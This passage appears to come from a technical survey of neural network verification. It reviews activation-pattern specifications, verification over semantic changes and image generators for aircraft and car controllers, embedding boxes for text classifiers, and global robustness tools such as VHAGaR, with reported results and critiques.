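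Sampling alone can also give a guarantee of this form, without any bounds. If 459 random inputs from the ball all have the right label, then with 99% confidence at least 99% of the ball does too. The more complicated method could add a limit on how badly the exceptions violate the bounds. Marzari and colleagues derive such limits from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the next input instead of a region. Suppose someone measures the network's error on 999 inputs from the same source as the future ones. With a probability of at least 99%, the error on the next input will be no larger than the 990th smallest of those errors. This holds for any network and any distribution, as long as the new input is drawn in the same way as the old ones, so it no longer applies if an attacker chooses the input. The 99% is an average over all inputs,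 and the network may do much worse on a rare kind.

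## Activation patterns as a description of the region

The methods so far describe a region by limits on the inputs, usually starting from an example. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) proposed describing the region by which of the network's neurons are on and which are off.

One handwritten 1 in the MNIST test set is at a distance of 0.53 from the closest training image, so at least one pixel differs by more than half the range from black to white. But a counterexample, which the network labels an 8, is only 0.2 away from that training image. Any ball around the training image that reaches the test image therefore also contains the counterexample. A better verifier would not help, because the network does not label every image in such a ball a 1.

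Distances like this are normal for MNIST. Two images are at a distance of 1 if even one pixel is black in one and white in the other, however similar the digits look. Even the two closest images of the same digit are more than 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that balls of radius 0.2 cover none of the MNIST test images.

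### Mining a pattern

An activation pattern is a list of neurons that must be on and a list of neurons that must be off. All other neurons can be in either state. An input follows the pattern if it puts every listed neuron into the required state, and the region is the set of all inputs that do. Every input follows the empty pattern, and adding a neuron to either list can shrink the region but never enlarge it.

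In the two-input example from the first section, the pattern "second neuron off" describes the triangle where x₁ is at most x₂, which is half of the unit square. In deeper networks, the region can consist of many such pieces.

Geng and colleagues find a pattern for a class by running the network on all training images of that class and counting how often each neuron is on. They list a neuron as "on" if it is on for at least a fraction δ of the images, and as "off" if it is on for at most a fraction 1 − δ.

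The paper's example uses a network of six neurons and ten green points. Eight of the points produce the states on, off, off, on, off, on. The other two differ only in turning the second neuron on. With δ = 1, the pattern fixes five neurons and leaves the second free, so all ten points follow it. With δ = 0.8, the pattern also fixes the second neuron as off, so the two points that turn it on no longer follow the pattern. Lowering δ therefore fixes more neurons and makes the region smaller.

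The table shows how many MNIST test images follow the patterns for three of the digits.

| δ | Zeros (of 980) | Others following the pattern for 0 | Ones (of 1,135) | Others following the pattern for 1 | Fives (of 892) | Others following the pattern for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 1,124 | 8 | 874 | 32 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 959 | 0 | 677 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 456 | 0 | 226 | 0 |
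| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 126 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

At δ = 1, 967 of the 980 zeros follow the pattern for 0, but so do 20 images of other digits. At δ = 0.99, only one image of another digit still follows it, but 192 of the zeros no longer do.

At δ = 0.99, only 79% of zeros follow the pattern, rather than 99%, because the rule applies to each neuron separately. A pattern may fix 750 neurons, and an image fails to follow it if even one of them is in the wrong state. If the exceptions were spread evenly over the images, almost no image would follow the pattern, so most exceptions must come from a minority of unusual digits.

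### Three properties of a pattern

Geng and colleagues check three properties:

- No input follows the patterns of two different classes. This is obvious if one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off. Otherwise a verifier has to prove it.
- Every input that follows the pattern of a class gets that class from the network. This covers the whole input space, with no limit on distance.
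- Every input that follows the pattern and also lies in a given ε-ball gets the class. This is easier to prove because the region is smaller.

If two patterns for different labels both have the second property, no input can follow both, since the network gives each input only one label. On MNIST, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that followed both patterns for any pair of digits at δ = 1. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no such input exists for any pair.

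### Why fixing neurons makes proofs easier

These experiments used the verifier Marabou, which replaces the ReLU of every fixed neuron with linear conditions, so it no longer has to split on that neuron.

With a mined pattern, the verifier therefore starts far down one branch of the search tree and can ignore the other branches. In a four-layer MNIST network, the pattern for the digit 0 at δ = 0.99 fixes 751 of the 1,024 neurons, which reduces the number of conceivable on/off patterns from about 10³⁰⁸ to 10⁸². The conditions on the fixed neurons also restrict the inputs, which probably makes many of the free neurons stable.

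For example, on one image of a 9, Marabou timed out on all nine wrong labels when it used the pattern for δ = 1 and a ball of radius 0.05. With the pattern for δ = 0.99, it finished all nine proofs within ten minutes each, even though the radius was larger, at 0.3.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST networks have four or six layers of 256 neurons. The verifier had to rule out nine wrong labels for the handwritten 1 whose neighbour has a counterexample at 0.2.

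| Region | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Same ball, pattern for δ = 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Same ball, pattern for δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole input space, pattern for δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the main result. Every possible image that follows this pattern gets the label 1, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1 follow it. This is the 84% in the paper's abstract, and it applies only to that digit. For the other digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images follow their digit's pattern at δ = 0.99, but Geng and colleagues report the proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1.

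Another test used seven MNIST tasks from the 2021 competition whose balls were known to contain a counterexample. With inputs restricted to those that follow the pattern for δ = 0.99, Marabou proved all seven at a radius of 0.05 and six at 0.3.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs and seven images, again with known counterexamples. No neuron was in the same state for every training image of a class, so there was no pattern at δ = 1. For each image, the verifier only had to rule out one wrong class, the one after the correct class in the dataset's list. At δ = 0.9 it did so for six of the seven images at a radius of 0.012, five at 0.024 and three at 0.12.

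Geng and colleagues describe the last radius as ten times the previous limit, and the space as 10³⁰⁷² times larger. That factor compares the whole balls, but the proof covers only the part of the larger ball that follows the pattern, which may be very small. On MNIST, patterns for δ = 0.9 cover between 3% and 14% of the test images of their class. The definition doesn't require the image at the centre to follow the pattern, so a proof could succeed simply because no image in the ball follows it.

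### Minimal patterns

Many neurons in a mined pattern may be unnecessary for the proof, but each one still excludes some inputs. Geng, Wang and colleagues therefore look for a minimal pattern, which is a verified pattern where freeing any neuron would make the property false. A class can have several minimal patterns of different sizes.

They offer three algorithms, all of which start from the mined pattern:

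- Coarsen frees one neuron at a time and runs the verifier. If the proof fails or takes more than five minutes, it fixes the neuron again. One pass is enough, because a neuron that was needed in a small region is also needed in any larger region that contains it.
- StochCoarsen frees a random group of neurons at once. If the proof succeeds, it continues from the smaller pattern, and otherwise it tries another group.
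- OptAdvPrune runs standard attacks to find counterexamples and notes which neurons each of them puts into the wrong state. It keeps those neurons fixed and frees the others. The resulting pattern excludes every counterexample the attacks found, but the verifier still has to check for ones they missed.

The table gives the results for three digits on the four-layer MNIST network. Each cell shows the number of fixed neurons and the share of the digit's test images that follow the pattern.

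| Method | Verifier calls | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern, δ = 0.99 | 1 | 751, 71.5% | 745, 70.1% | 712, 75.2% |
| Coarsen | 712 to 751 | 480, 98.8% | 491, 98.6% | 506, 97.5% |
| StochCoarsen | 25 to 33 | 532, 93.0% | 559, 93.7% | 562, 93.6% |
| OptAdvPrune | 15 to 21 | 618, 81.3% | 630, 85.5% | 699, 84.1% |

Freeing about a third of the fixed neurons raised coverage from around 70% to more than 97%. StochCoarsen achieved most of this gain with about 4% of the verifier calls. On a breast-cancer classifier with four layers of 32 neurons, Coarsen reduced the pattern for one class from 102 neurons to 31 and raised its coverage of test data from 81% to 95%.

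The region's estimated volume grew by a factor of up to 10⁹ on MNIST, but with 784 pixels this means the sides of a box grew by less than 3% on average.

The mined pattern for the digit 1 covers 70% of the test images here but 84% in the 2023 paper, although the network and δ are the same. In a 2024 version of the paper, Geng and colleagues also accept a pattern as verified if the proof holds only inside an ε-ball, so some of these proofs may not cover the whole input space. They describe the set that OptAdvPrune finds as an upper bound on the neurons that any minimal pattern needs, but it can't be one, because on the breast-cancer network it contained only 25 of the 31 neurons in Coarsen's pattern.

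The largest network they studied was VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, and they looked only at the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers. The network was too large for the verifier, so the patterns are unproven estimates from OptAdvPrune. The patterns cover 23% to 41% of the test images in five classes. In two of these classes, they cover fewer images than the mined pattern, which should be impossible because freeing neurons can only enlarge the region.

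*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar idea to a network's parts instead of its input regions. Its method removes components until it reaches a circuit that would no longer agree with the full network if any single component were removed.

### What a verified pattern guarantees

The pattern comes from the network under test, so it isn't independent evidence of the right answer. In the extreme case, a "pattern" could just require the score for 1 to be the highest. Every input that satisfies it is labeled 1 by definition, and it covers every 1 in the test set that the network classifies correctly. Proving that these inputs are labeled 1 is trivial, and the same proof would work for a bad network.

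Connecting a pattern of hidden neurons to the label takes a real proof, so these patterns are not empty in this way. But the more inputs a verified pattern covers, the closer it comes to the set of all inputs with that label. A verified pattern for 0 can't contain a zero that the network mislabels, so one with 98.8% coverage must include nearly all the zeros the network gets right.

Geng and colleagues reply that specifying by hand which images are a 1 would be no easier than programming a digit classifier directly, so they think the specification has to be learned as well. They call the verified pattern a reasonable machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, "to some extent". They also found test images that follow the pattern of a different digit from their label, including one labelled 7 that follows the pattern for 1. They argue that the label is often wrong in such cases, since people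 would classify the digit the same way as the network.

Inputs that follow no pattern get no guarantee. At δ = 0.99, about 22% of MNIST test images don't follow the pattern of their own digit. The known counterexamples in the seven MNIST tasks don't follow the pattern either, which is why the proofs succeed even though these images are still in the balls and the network still mislabels them.

Accepting a label only if the input follows the pattern for it would not necessarily catch adversarial examples, because the properties above don't rule out a small change that moves a 7 into the pattern for 1. The network would then label it 1, as the proof requires, and the check would accept that label. On VGG-19, Geng and colleagues generated 100 adversarial examples for each selected image, and the pattern check rejected all of them. But they apparently used the pattern for the image's original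 class, which a misclassified image should not follow anyway. In practice, the check would have to use the pattern for the class the network outputs, and an attacker who knew the patterns could try to make an input that follows it.

The region can also contain meaningless images. If a pattern fixed only neurons in the first layer, its region would be convex, so it would contain the average of any two images in it. The average of a 1 leaning left and a 1 leaning right is a faint X. If a pattern includes neurons in deeper layers, its region doesn't have to contain such averages, but the mining rule uses only real digits and does nothing to exclude other images.

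Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their larger balls contain "both garbage and good images". They treat a counterexample that looks like a digit as a real failure and use a garbage one to refine the pattern. This is a sensible way to handle counterexamples, but it doesn't help when the proof succeeds. The proof then shows that the network labels everything in the region a 1, including the garbage, which a good classifier doesn't need to do.

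### Rules on a single layer

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a related tool that has been in development since 2019. The tool trains a decision tree to predict the label from the activations of one layer instead of the whole network. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, which may require neurons to be on or off or to stay above or below certain values.

In their MNIST example, a rule for the digit 5 covered 78% of the fives in a separate test set, and Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. But the rule used the network's last layer, whose ten neurons apparently are the scores for the ten digits, so it comes close to the empty case above. The proof also limited the pixels and activations to the ranges found in the 4,332 training images that satisfy the rule. A rule for the digit 2, which used on/off states in the 32-neuron layer before, covered only 18% of the twos,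 and after 20 minutes Marabou had ruled out six of the nine wrong labels. For CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, Gopinath and colleagues extracted rules but proved none. When a rule predicted that CLIP's answer was correct, the answer was correct for 67% of the test images.

An engineer can also use an activation pattern as a step in proving that every input in a chosen box gets a certain output. The verifier first proves that every input that follows some pattern in a middle layer gets this output, and then that every input in the box follows the pattern. The first proof can be reused for other boxes, and the second involves only the layers up to the middle one. The guarantee covers every input in the box, whether or not the pattern has any meaning.

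## Image generators and semantic changes: replacing pixels with a few meaningful inputs

When a room gets brighter, every pixel in a photograph of it changes, but a single number can describe the change. A verifier can treat that number as the only input, so the region has an effective input dimension of one, even if its darkest and brightest pictures differ by 100 brightness steps in every pixel.

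With so few dimensions, splitting the input region becomes practical again, as it is for aircraft controllers verified over wide boxes of physical variables. The hard part is choosing the dimensions. DLV picked hidden neurons with extreme activations. Later methods use either inputs that are meaningful to people or the inputs of an image generator, and their proofs cover only the pictures those inputs can produce.

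### Brightness, contrast and colour

In *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) define a feature neighbourhood of a picture x as the set of all pictures f(x, δ), where δ runs from 0 to some limit. For brightness, f adds δ to every pixel. They also study contrast, hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful the picture is) and lightness.

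Most verifiers take a box of pixel values as input. The smallest box or ε-ball that holds every picture a semantic change can produce can also contain other pictures, which cause false alarms. Suppose a picture has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both at 0.5, and the network's correct class leads by 0.3 + x₁ − x₂. Brightening the picture by up to 0.4 raises both pixels equally, so the lead stays at 0.3. But the enclosing box also contains a picture in which only x₂ has risen by 0.4, where the lead is −0.1. The verifier would report this picture as a counterexample, although no change in brightness produces it.

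The remedy is to put f in front of the network as an extra layer. In the example, this layer turns the single input δ into two pixels, both equal to 0.5 + δ. Linear bound propagation then expresses the lead in terms of δ, the two δs cancel, and the bound is exactly 0.3. For hue, saturation and lightness on ImageNet pictures, the layer would take more than 60 gigabytes, so Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen store only the nonzero weights.

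Rotation is harder to encode because each pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes. In 2019, Mislav Balunović and colleagues bounded these curves above and below with linear formulas, which they fitted to random samples and then refined by optimisation.

The competition benchmark MetaRoom does not use such an encoding. It tests image classifiers for indoor robots against a camera that moves along one axis or turns about another. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the verifier receives only the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, so a one-dimensional region becomes a box with 5,376 dimensions. The best tools solved 99 or 100 of the 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

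### Predicting how far the next proof can reach

Even with the extra layer, bounds become loose over a wide range of δ, so the verifier has to split the range into pieces. If the pieces are equal, they must all be small enough for the hardest part of the range, so the verifier checks more pieces than necessary elsewhere. Repeated halving wastes time on attempts to verify pieces that are still too long.

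Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's tool, VeeP, starts at δ = 0 and predicts how long the next piece should be. It fits one curve to the lower bounds on the lead from recent attempts and another to the length proved per second. It then picks the length that it predicts will give the fastest progress while keeping the lead above zero. In one ImageNet example, the first three pieces had lengths of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.0028, and VeeP eventually reached the target of 0.2. A bad prediction slows VeeP down but can't produce a false proof, because an ordinary sound verifier checks each piece.

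For each picture, they first searched a grid of δ values for the nearest counterexample. The table shows how much of the range up to that counterexample the tools proved on average. Each run had 90 minutes on one graphics processor, or three hours on eight for ResNet18 and AlexNet. The units of δ differ between features.

| Dataset and network | Neurons | Feature | Nearest counterexample | VeeP | Repeated halving |
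|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,000 | brightness | 0.61 | 100% in 0.5 min | 100% in 1.2 min |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50,000 | brightness and contrast | 0.134 each | 94% in 55 min | 59% in 86 min |
| CIFAR-10, small ResNet | 311,000 | hue | 3.36 | 99% in 28 min | 62% in 59 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | brightness | 0.41 | 100% in 88 min | 58% in 150 min |
| ImageNet, small AlexNet | 444,000 | hue | 0.99 | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min |
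| ImageNet, AlexNet | 600,000 | lightness | 0.32 | 93% in 162 min | 3% in 180 min |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the brightness range for ResNet18 is about 105/255, or 13 times the usual ε of 8/255. The region VeeP verified is only a line through a ball of that radius, so it has no volume. Full balls of that radius around some CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes would overlap.

Adding a second feature makes verification much slower. On the fully connected MNIST network, brightness alone took 2 minutes, while brightness and contrast together took 55. VeeP supports at most two features, and the user has to specify them. Fog or a dirty lens would need its own formula.

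### A generator for runway pictures

A feature neighbourhood still starts from one existing picture, whereas a vehicle's camera keeps producing new ones. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, therefore trained a second network to draw what the camera would see. (This Katz is not the Katz of *Reluplex*.)

The controller steers a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network takes an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale picture from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Stating the safety property over pixels would require defining every picture that looks like a runway.

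The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network is trained to produce pictures and another to distinguish them from real ones. Its four inputs are the state variables p and θ and two latent variables, which are numbers with no meaning fixed in advance. The latent variables account for differences between pictures taken at the same p and θ. Here they mainly need to capture how the dashes of the centreline look from different points along the runway. The training data were 10,000 flight-simulator pictures, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway.

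The generator's output is the controller's input, so Katz and colleagues joined the two into one network with four inputs instead of 128. Their verifier needed simple ReLU layers, so they first trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the original generator.

They let p range from −11 to 11 metres and θ from −30° to 30°, and cut this rectangle into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier computed the lowest and highest steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. The equations of motion then gave every cell the aircraft could reach in the next step. By following these steps, Katz and colleagues proved two properties for the pictures the generator can draw:

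- The aircraft never leaves the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. The analysis is inconclusive for starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.
- From anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°, the aircraft is in a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

The researchers had trained the generator with latent variables between −1 and 1. After the first verification results, they noticed that it often drew flawed pictures near the ends of this range, so they cut the range to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the latent square. Excluding impossible pictures is reasonable, and their measure of how well the generator matches the training pictures hardly changed. But they adjusted the input region after seeing where the analysis worked poorly.

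### Joining several steps into one network

The earlier method computed a set of reachable states much larger than the true one. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) traced this to two causes. The method combined the largest heading error in a cell with the largest steering angle, even if no single state produces both, which is the dependency problem again. It also rounded the result up to whole cells after every step.

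Cai and colleagues analyse the generator, the controller and the motion together, which preserves the connection between state and steering. They also chain two or three time steps into one larger network and round up only at the end. In the taxiing case, the final region near the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 383 when they analysed one step at a time, and to 240 when they chained two. The two-step analysis took 3,955 hours of computing time, summed over several machines, compared with 51 hours for the one-step version.

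They also studied a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided distances of 0 to 60 metres and speeds of 0 to 30 metres per second into 100 × 100 cells. The controller decides 20 times per second, so a car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers only 1.5 centimetres between decisions, while a cell is 60 centimetres long. Rounding to whole cells can therefore put the car one cell closer after each step, until it appears to hit the obstacle. The one-step analysis proved none of the cells safe. The three-step analysis proved 2,669 safe, simulations found crashes from another 3,463, and 3,868 remained undecided.

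The braking generator has four latent variables, each drawn from a standard normal distribution during training. The proofs allow only values between −0.01 and 0.01, and the probability that all four fall in that range is about 4 in a billion. The proofs therefore cover a wide range of distances and speeds, but almost none of the variation in scenery that the generator can produce.

Competition benchmarks suggest that a generator's size alone doesn't prevent verification. The cGAN benchmark joins a generator of road pictures to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs: the requested distance and four latent variables. The verifier checks whether the estimated distance stays close to the requested one. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each solved all 21 instances,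 proving 9 and finding counterexamples for 12. The input ranges are small, though, and a proof shows only that the two networks agree, not that the pictures look like real roads.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

If a latent variable has no known meaning, nobody can tell whether a range such as ±0.8 includes rain or a low sun. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) therefore made each latent variable a physical quantity they chose, such as a measure of the lighting. They trained the generator on simulator pictures labelled with these quantities, so a box of latent values corresponds to a stated range of conditions. The latent variables can only rescale and shift the values in the picture's channels, so the vehicle's state determines the shapes in the scene.

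The proof lets conditions change from one time step to the next, so it also covers lights that flicker 20 times per second. Covering such cases makes the proof harder to complete but errs on the side of safety.

Akinwande and colleagues also improved the verification. Besides following the car forwards, they work backwards from a crash to find the states that could lead to one, and show that the car's possible states avoid them. On Cai and colleagues' greyscale braking benchmark, with the original GAN, they settled all 10,000 cells in 1,043 GPU-hours, proving 6,536 safe and finding a crash from at least one state in each of the other 3,464. Few of these crashes are due to the controller, since by the benchmark's equations of motion, even full braking from the start would be too late in about 32% of the states.

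For colour pictures they used their own generator, which has 29,000 parameters compared with 3.9 million for the GAN. After 550 GPU-hours, they had proved 4,677 cells safe, found crashes from 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all of which they had not yet analysed. To get these results, they replaced the benchmark's distance estimator, which uses attention layers, with a simpler convolutional one. In a separate test of 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional estimator and 10 with an attention-based one of the original size, though the attention-based estimator was more than twice as accurate.

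### Checking generated pictures against real ones

There is no general rule for how many latent variables are enough. Each one adds to the computation, especially when the verifier joins several steps. For example, three steps with four latent variables each, plus the two state variables, make 14 inputs. Anything the latent variables leave out stays as it was in the training pictures. If those pictures never show another aircraft on the runway, the proof doesn't cover that situation.

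Real pictures will almost never match generated ones exactly, however good the generator is. A generator with four inputs can cover at most a four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of runway pictures, and a little sensor noise in every pixel is enough to move a picture off that surface. It is therefore more useful to measure how far real pictures are from the surface than to check whether they lie on it.

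Katz and colleagues used the verifier to find, for each training picture, the closest picture the generator could draw at the same state. In the worst match for their final generator, the line at the edge of the runway had shifted slightly. They also identified a worse generator this way, which seemed to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes. In simulations, the aircraft followed similar paths with real and generated pictures. But the "real" pictures came from the same simulator and the same 200 metres of runway as the training data, so these comparisons can't reveal problems in other weather or on another runway.

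Akinwande and colleagues compared generators on simulator pictures kept out of training. Their colour generator scored 0.82 and the GAN 0.49 on a scale where 1 means an identical structure. The colour generator's root-mean-square error was 0.118, which is at least 15 of 255 brightness steps, depending on how they scaled the pixels. They state that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces.

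A real picture that the generator cannot produce could lead to a steering angle outside the computed limits. The aircraft might then enter a cell that the analysis had ruled out, and the guarantees about its later path would no longer apply.

One way to try to close the gap is to prove the property for all pictures within some distance r of a generated one, but this makes every pixel an input again. Katz and colleagues suggest a step in this direction for future work, which is to add noise to generated pictures. For the colour driving pictures, covering an error of 15 brightness steps would require a radius nearly twice the usual 8/255 around every picture the generator can produce.

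The distance r would also be estimated from samples. Even if 99% of real pictures lay within r of a generated one, a 16-second taxiing run with one picture per second would have a 15% chance of including a picture farther away than r, if such pictures occur independently.

### Boxes of sentences

Text classifiers have a similar gap. An embedding function turns a sentence into a list of numbers, which a smaller network can classify. Most points in embedding space correspond to no sentence, whereas every point in pixel space is a picture, even if it is only static. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that the ε-ball around one sentence may contain no other valid sentence. A proof for such a ball would cover only the sentence at its centre.

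A larger ball is more likely to contain other sentences but is harder to verify. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, found this trade-off and reduced it by fitting boxes to groups of sentences. They start with one sentence and generate variants with the same meaning, using spelling mistakes, changed words and paraphrases from a language model. They then use the smallest box that contains all the embeddings as the region, sometimes rotating it for a closer fit.

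For example, if two variants have embeddings (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.1), a ball around the first needs a half-width of 0.5 to reach the second, which gives it an area of 1. The smallest box containing both has an area of 0.05. Casadio and colleagues found that fitted boxes were easier to verify than balls and also contained more new sentences with the same meaning. The improvement came partly from the boxes' size and partly from their shape. Training the classifier on the worst points an attack found inside the boxes made them even easier to verify.

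The program that writes the variants now largely determines the region, and it can make mistakes. In one test sentence, a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is human. A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being human. If the box contains the rephrased sentence, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels it.

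The safeNLP competition benchmark, where SobolBox wrongly reported so many properties as true, uses such boxes for questions about whether a chatbot is human and for medical queries. Its classifiers have 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. α,β-CROWN settled every instance, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for the rest. Since the embedding can't be reversed, it is unclear how many of those counterexamples correspond to a sentence that somebody could type.

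## TwoSafe and VHAGaR: robustness for every pair of nearby inputs

Most of the regions so far were built around chosen examples. Global robustness instead requires consistent behaviour over the whole domain, usually a box that contains every possible input, so a proof would also cover inputs that nobody has collected yet.

The simplest version requires that, for every x and y in the domain,

if x and y are within distance ε, they get the same label.

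### Why the simplest version fails

No useful classifier has this property. If a network labels one picture a cat and another a dog, we can fade the first into the second in steps smaller than ε, and every picture along the way is in the box. The label has to change at some step, and the pictures just before and after the change are a counterexample. This works however small ε is, so only a network that gives every input the same label has the property.

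The argument needs a connected domain. If an input is categorical, such as yes or no, there is no path between its values, so the label may change when that input changes, but not while all the categorical inputs stay the same.

One way around the problem is to limit changes in the outputs instead of the labels, so that a given output differs by at most δ between any two inputs within ε of each other. This suits controllers, such as those that set a steering angle, where the output should not jump. For a classifier, it guarantees that the label stays the same only when the top class leads by more than 2δ, since each score can change by up to δ.

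### Requiring agreement only where the network is confident

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, still compared labels but ignored label changes that start from an uncertain prediction. They measured confidence with the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two classes, if the higher score leads by g, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), so a lead of 2.2 gives 90% confidence and a lead of 4.6 gives 99%.

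There are two versions of the property, both with a confidence threshold τ:

- The asymmetric version requires that if the confidence at x is above τ, every input within ε of x has the same label as x.
- The symmetric version requires two inputs within ε of each other to have the same label only if the confidence is above τ at both.

Athavale and colleagues, who introduced the symmetric version in 2026, give an example with one input x and two scores, x and 0. The label changes at x = 0, and the confidence is above 75% only when x is more than about 1.1 from zero. With ε = 1.5 and τ = 75%, the asymmetric property fails because the input 1.1 has one label with just over 75% confidence, while −0.4, which is 1.5 away, has the other label with 60% confidence. The symmetric property holds because inputs with different labels and confidence above 75% are at least about 2.2 apart, which is more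 than ε.

On a box, the asymmetric property at distance ε implies the symmetric one at 2ε. If two confident inputs had different labels and were at most 2ε apart, the point halfway between them would need both labels.

The symmetric version makes sense for a system that passes low-confidence cases to a person, although an attacker could still push a confident input below the threshold and force the system to refuse it. A system that acts on every prediction needs the asymmetric version.

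### Two runs of the network

A counterexample here is a pair of inputs, rather than the single input that would disprove local robustness around a given picture, so the verifier has to reason about two runs of the network at once. Computer scientists call such a requirement a 2-safety property. The standard approach is to put two copies of the network side by side and verify them as one network.

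Using two copies of the network doubles the number of inputs and neurons, which squares the number of on/off patterns. A network with 15 ReLUs has about 33,000 patterns, and two copies have about a billion. The region is also the whole domain, where far fewer neurons are stable than in a small ball.

The 2024 solver gave the two copies to Marabou. Marabou can't handle softmax, so the solver replaced softmax with a combination of maximum functions and 35 straight-line segments. The resulting error in the confidence is at most 0.01 with two classes, but by the paper's formula it can reach 0.34 with five. The solver worked on small networks, with at most 15 ReLUs, that predict things like credit risk. For the credit network, it found counterexamples at thresholds below 70% and proved robustness above 75%.

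The other three networks passed at the tested thresholds above 50%. This is less impressive than it sounds because confidence is never below 50% with two classes, so a network that passed at every threshold above 50% would have to give the same label throughout each connected part of its domain.

### VHAGaR

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) presents VHAGaR, a tool that computes the threshold instead of asking the user for one. VHAGaR measures confidence by the lead itself, without softmax. For a given class and kind of change, it looks for the smallest lead that guarantees the change can't alter the label. The network has to be confident only about the original picture, so the property is asymmetric.

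VHAGaR searches the pictures whose label an allowed change can alter for the one with the largest lead. Any picture with a larger lead keeps its label under every allowed change. The search is a mixed-integer program with two copies of the network, one for the original picture and one for the changed picture.

The solver Gurobi gradually narrows the range that contains the threshold. Each pair it finds gives a lower limit, and its relaxations give an upper limit. The user can stop the solver at any time, and every picture with a lead above the upper limit is guaranteed to be robust. The guarantee may or may not extend to leads between the two limits.

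Analyzing two copies of the network would usually take far too long without some way to link them. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate their solution with a network that has 16 pixels, four neurons in the first layer and two in the second. The change blackens one pixel, which feeds into only one first-layer neuron, so the other three have the same values in both copies. The affected neuron has a positive weight for that pixel, so blackening it can only lower the neuron's value. This can only lower one second-layer neuron and raise the other.

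The two copies together have 12 on/off variables, which allow 4,096 combinations. Three pairs of neurons are now identical, so each pair has two possible states, and three pairs are ordered, so each has three. That leaves 2³ × 3³ = 216 combinations.

VHAGaR also runs an attack on up to 10,000 starting pictures at once. The attack raises each picture's lead while making sure that a change can still alter its label, which gives the solver a good lower limit early. With both the attack and the links between the copies, VHAGaR was 79 times as fast as the plain encoding. Without the attack it was only 1.7 times slower, so most of the gain came from linking the copies.

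It supports seven kinds of change: small changes to every pixel, brightness, contrast, a black square, arbitrary changes within a square patch, shifts, and rotation by a fixed angle. The table shows some results, averaged over pairs of an original class and a wrong class. Leads are percentages of the largest lead that any input can produce, and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Network (neurons) | Change | Lead needed for the guarantee | Largest lead in the dataset | Time |
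|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained (100) | every pixel ±0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 4 min |
| MNIST, adversarially trained (100) | every pixel ±0.1 | 80–81% | 73% | 0.4 min |
| MNIST, convolutional (550) | every pixel ±0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 min |
| MNIST, convolutional (2,077) | every pixel ±0.05 | 25% | 42% | 5 min |
| MNIST, convolutional (2,077) | brighter by up to 0.25 | 21–23% | 42% | 65 min |
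| MNIST, convolutional (2,077) | rotation by 1° | 59–61% | 42% | 2 min |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional (550) | every pixel ±0.05 | 30–59% | 46% | 178 min |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (664) | patch of up to 9×9 pixels | 51–62% | 43% | 63 min |

Ten classes make 90 such pairs, so checking them all takes much longer than the times shown, unless the runs are done in parallel.

For the largest network, the guarantee against changes of 0.05 applies to pictures whose lead is above 25% of the maximum. The highest lead in the dataset is 42%, so some real digits qualify, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do not report how many. For rotation by 1°, typically no digit in the dataset qualifies.

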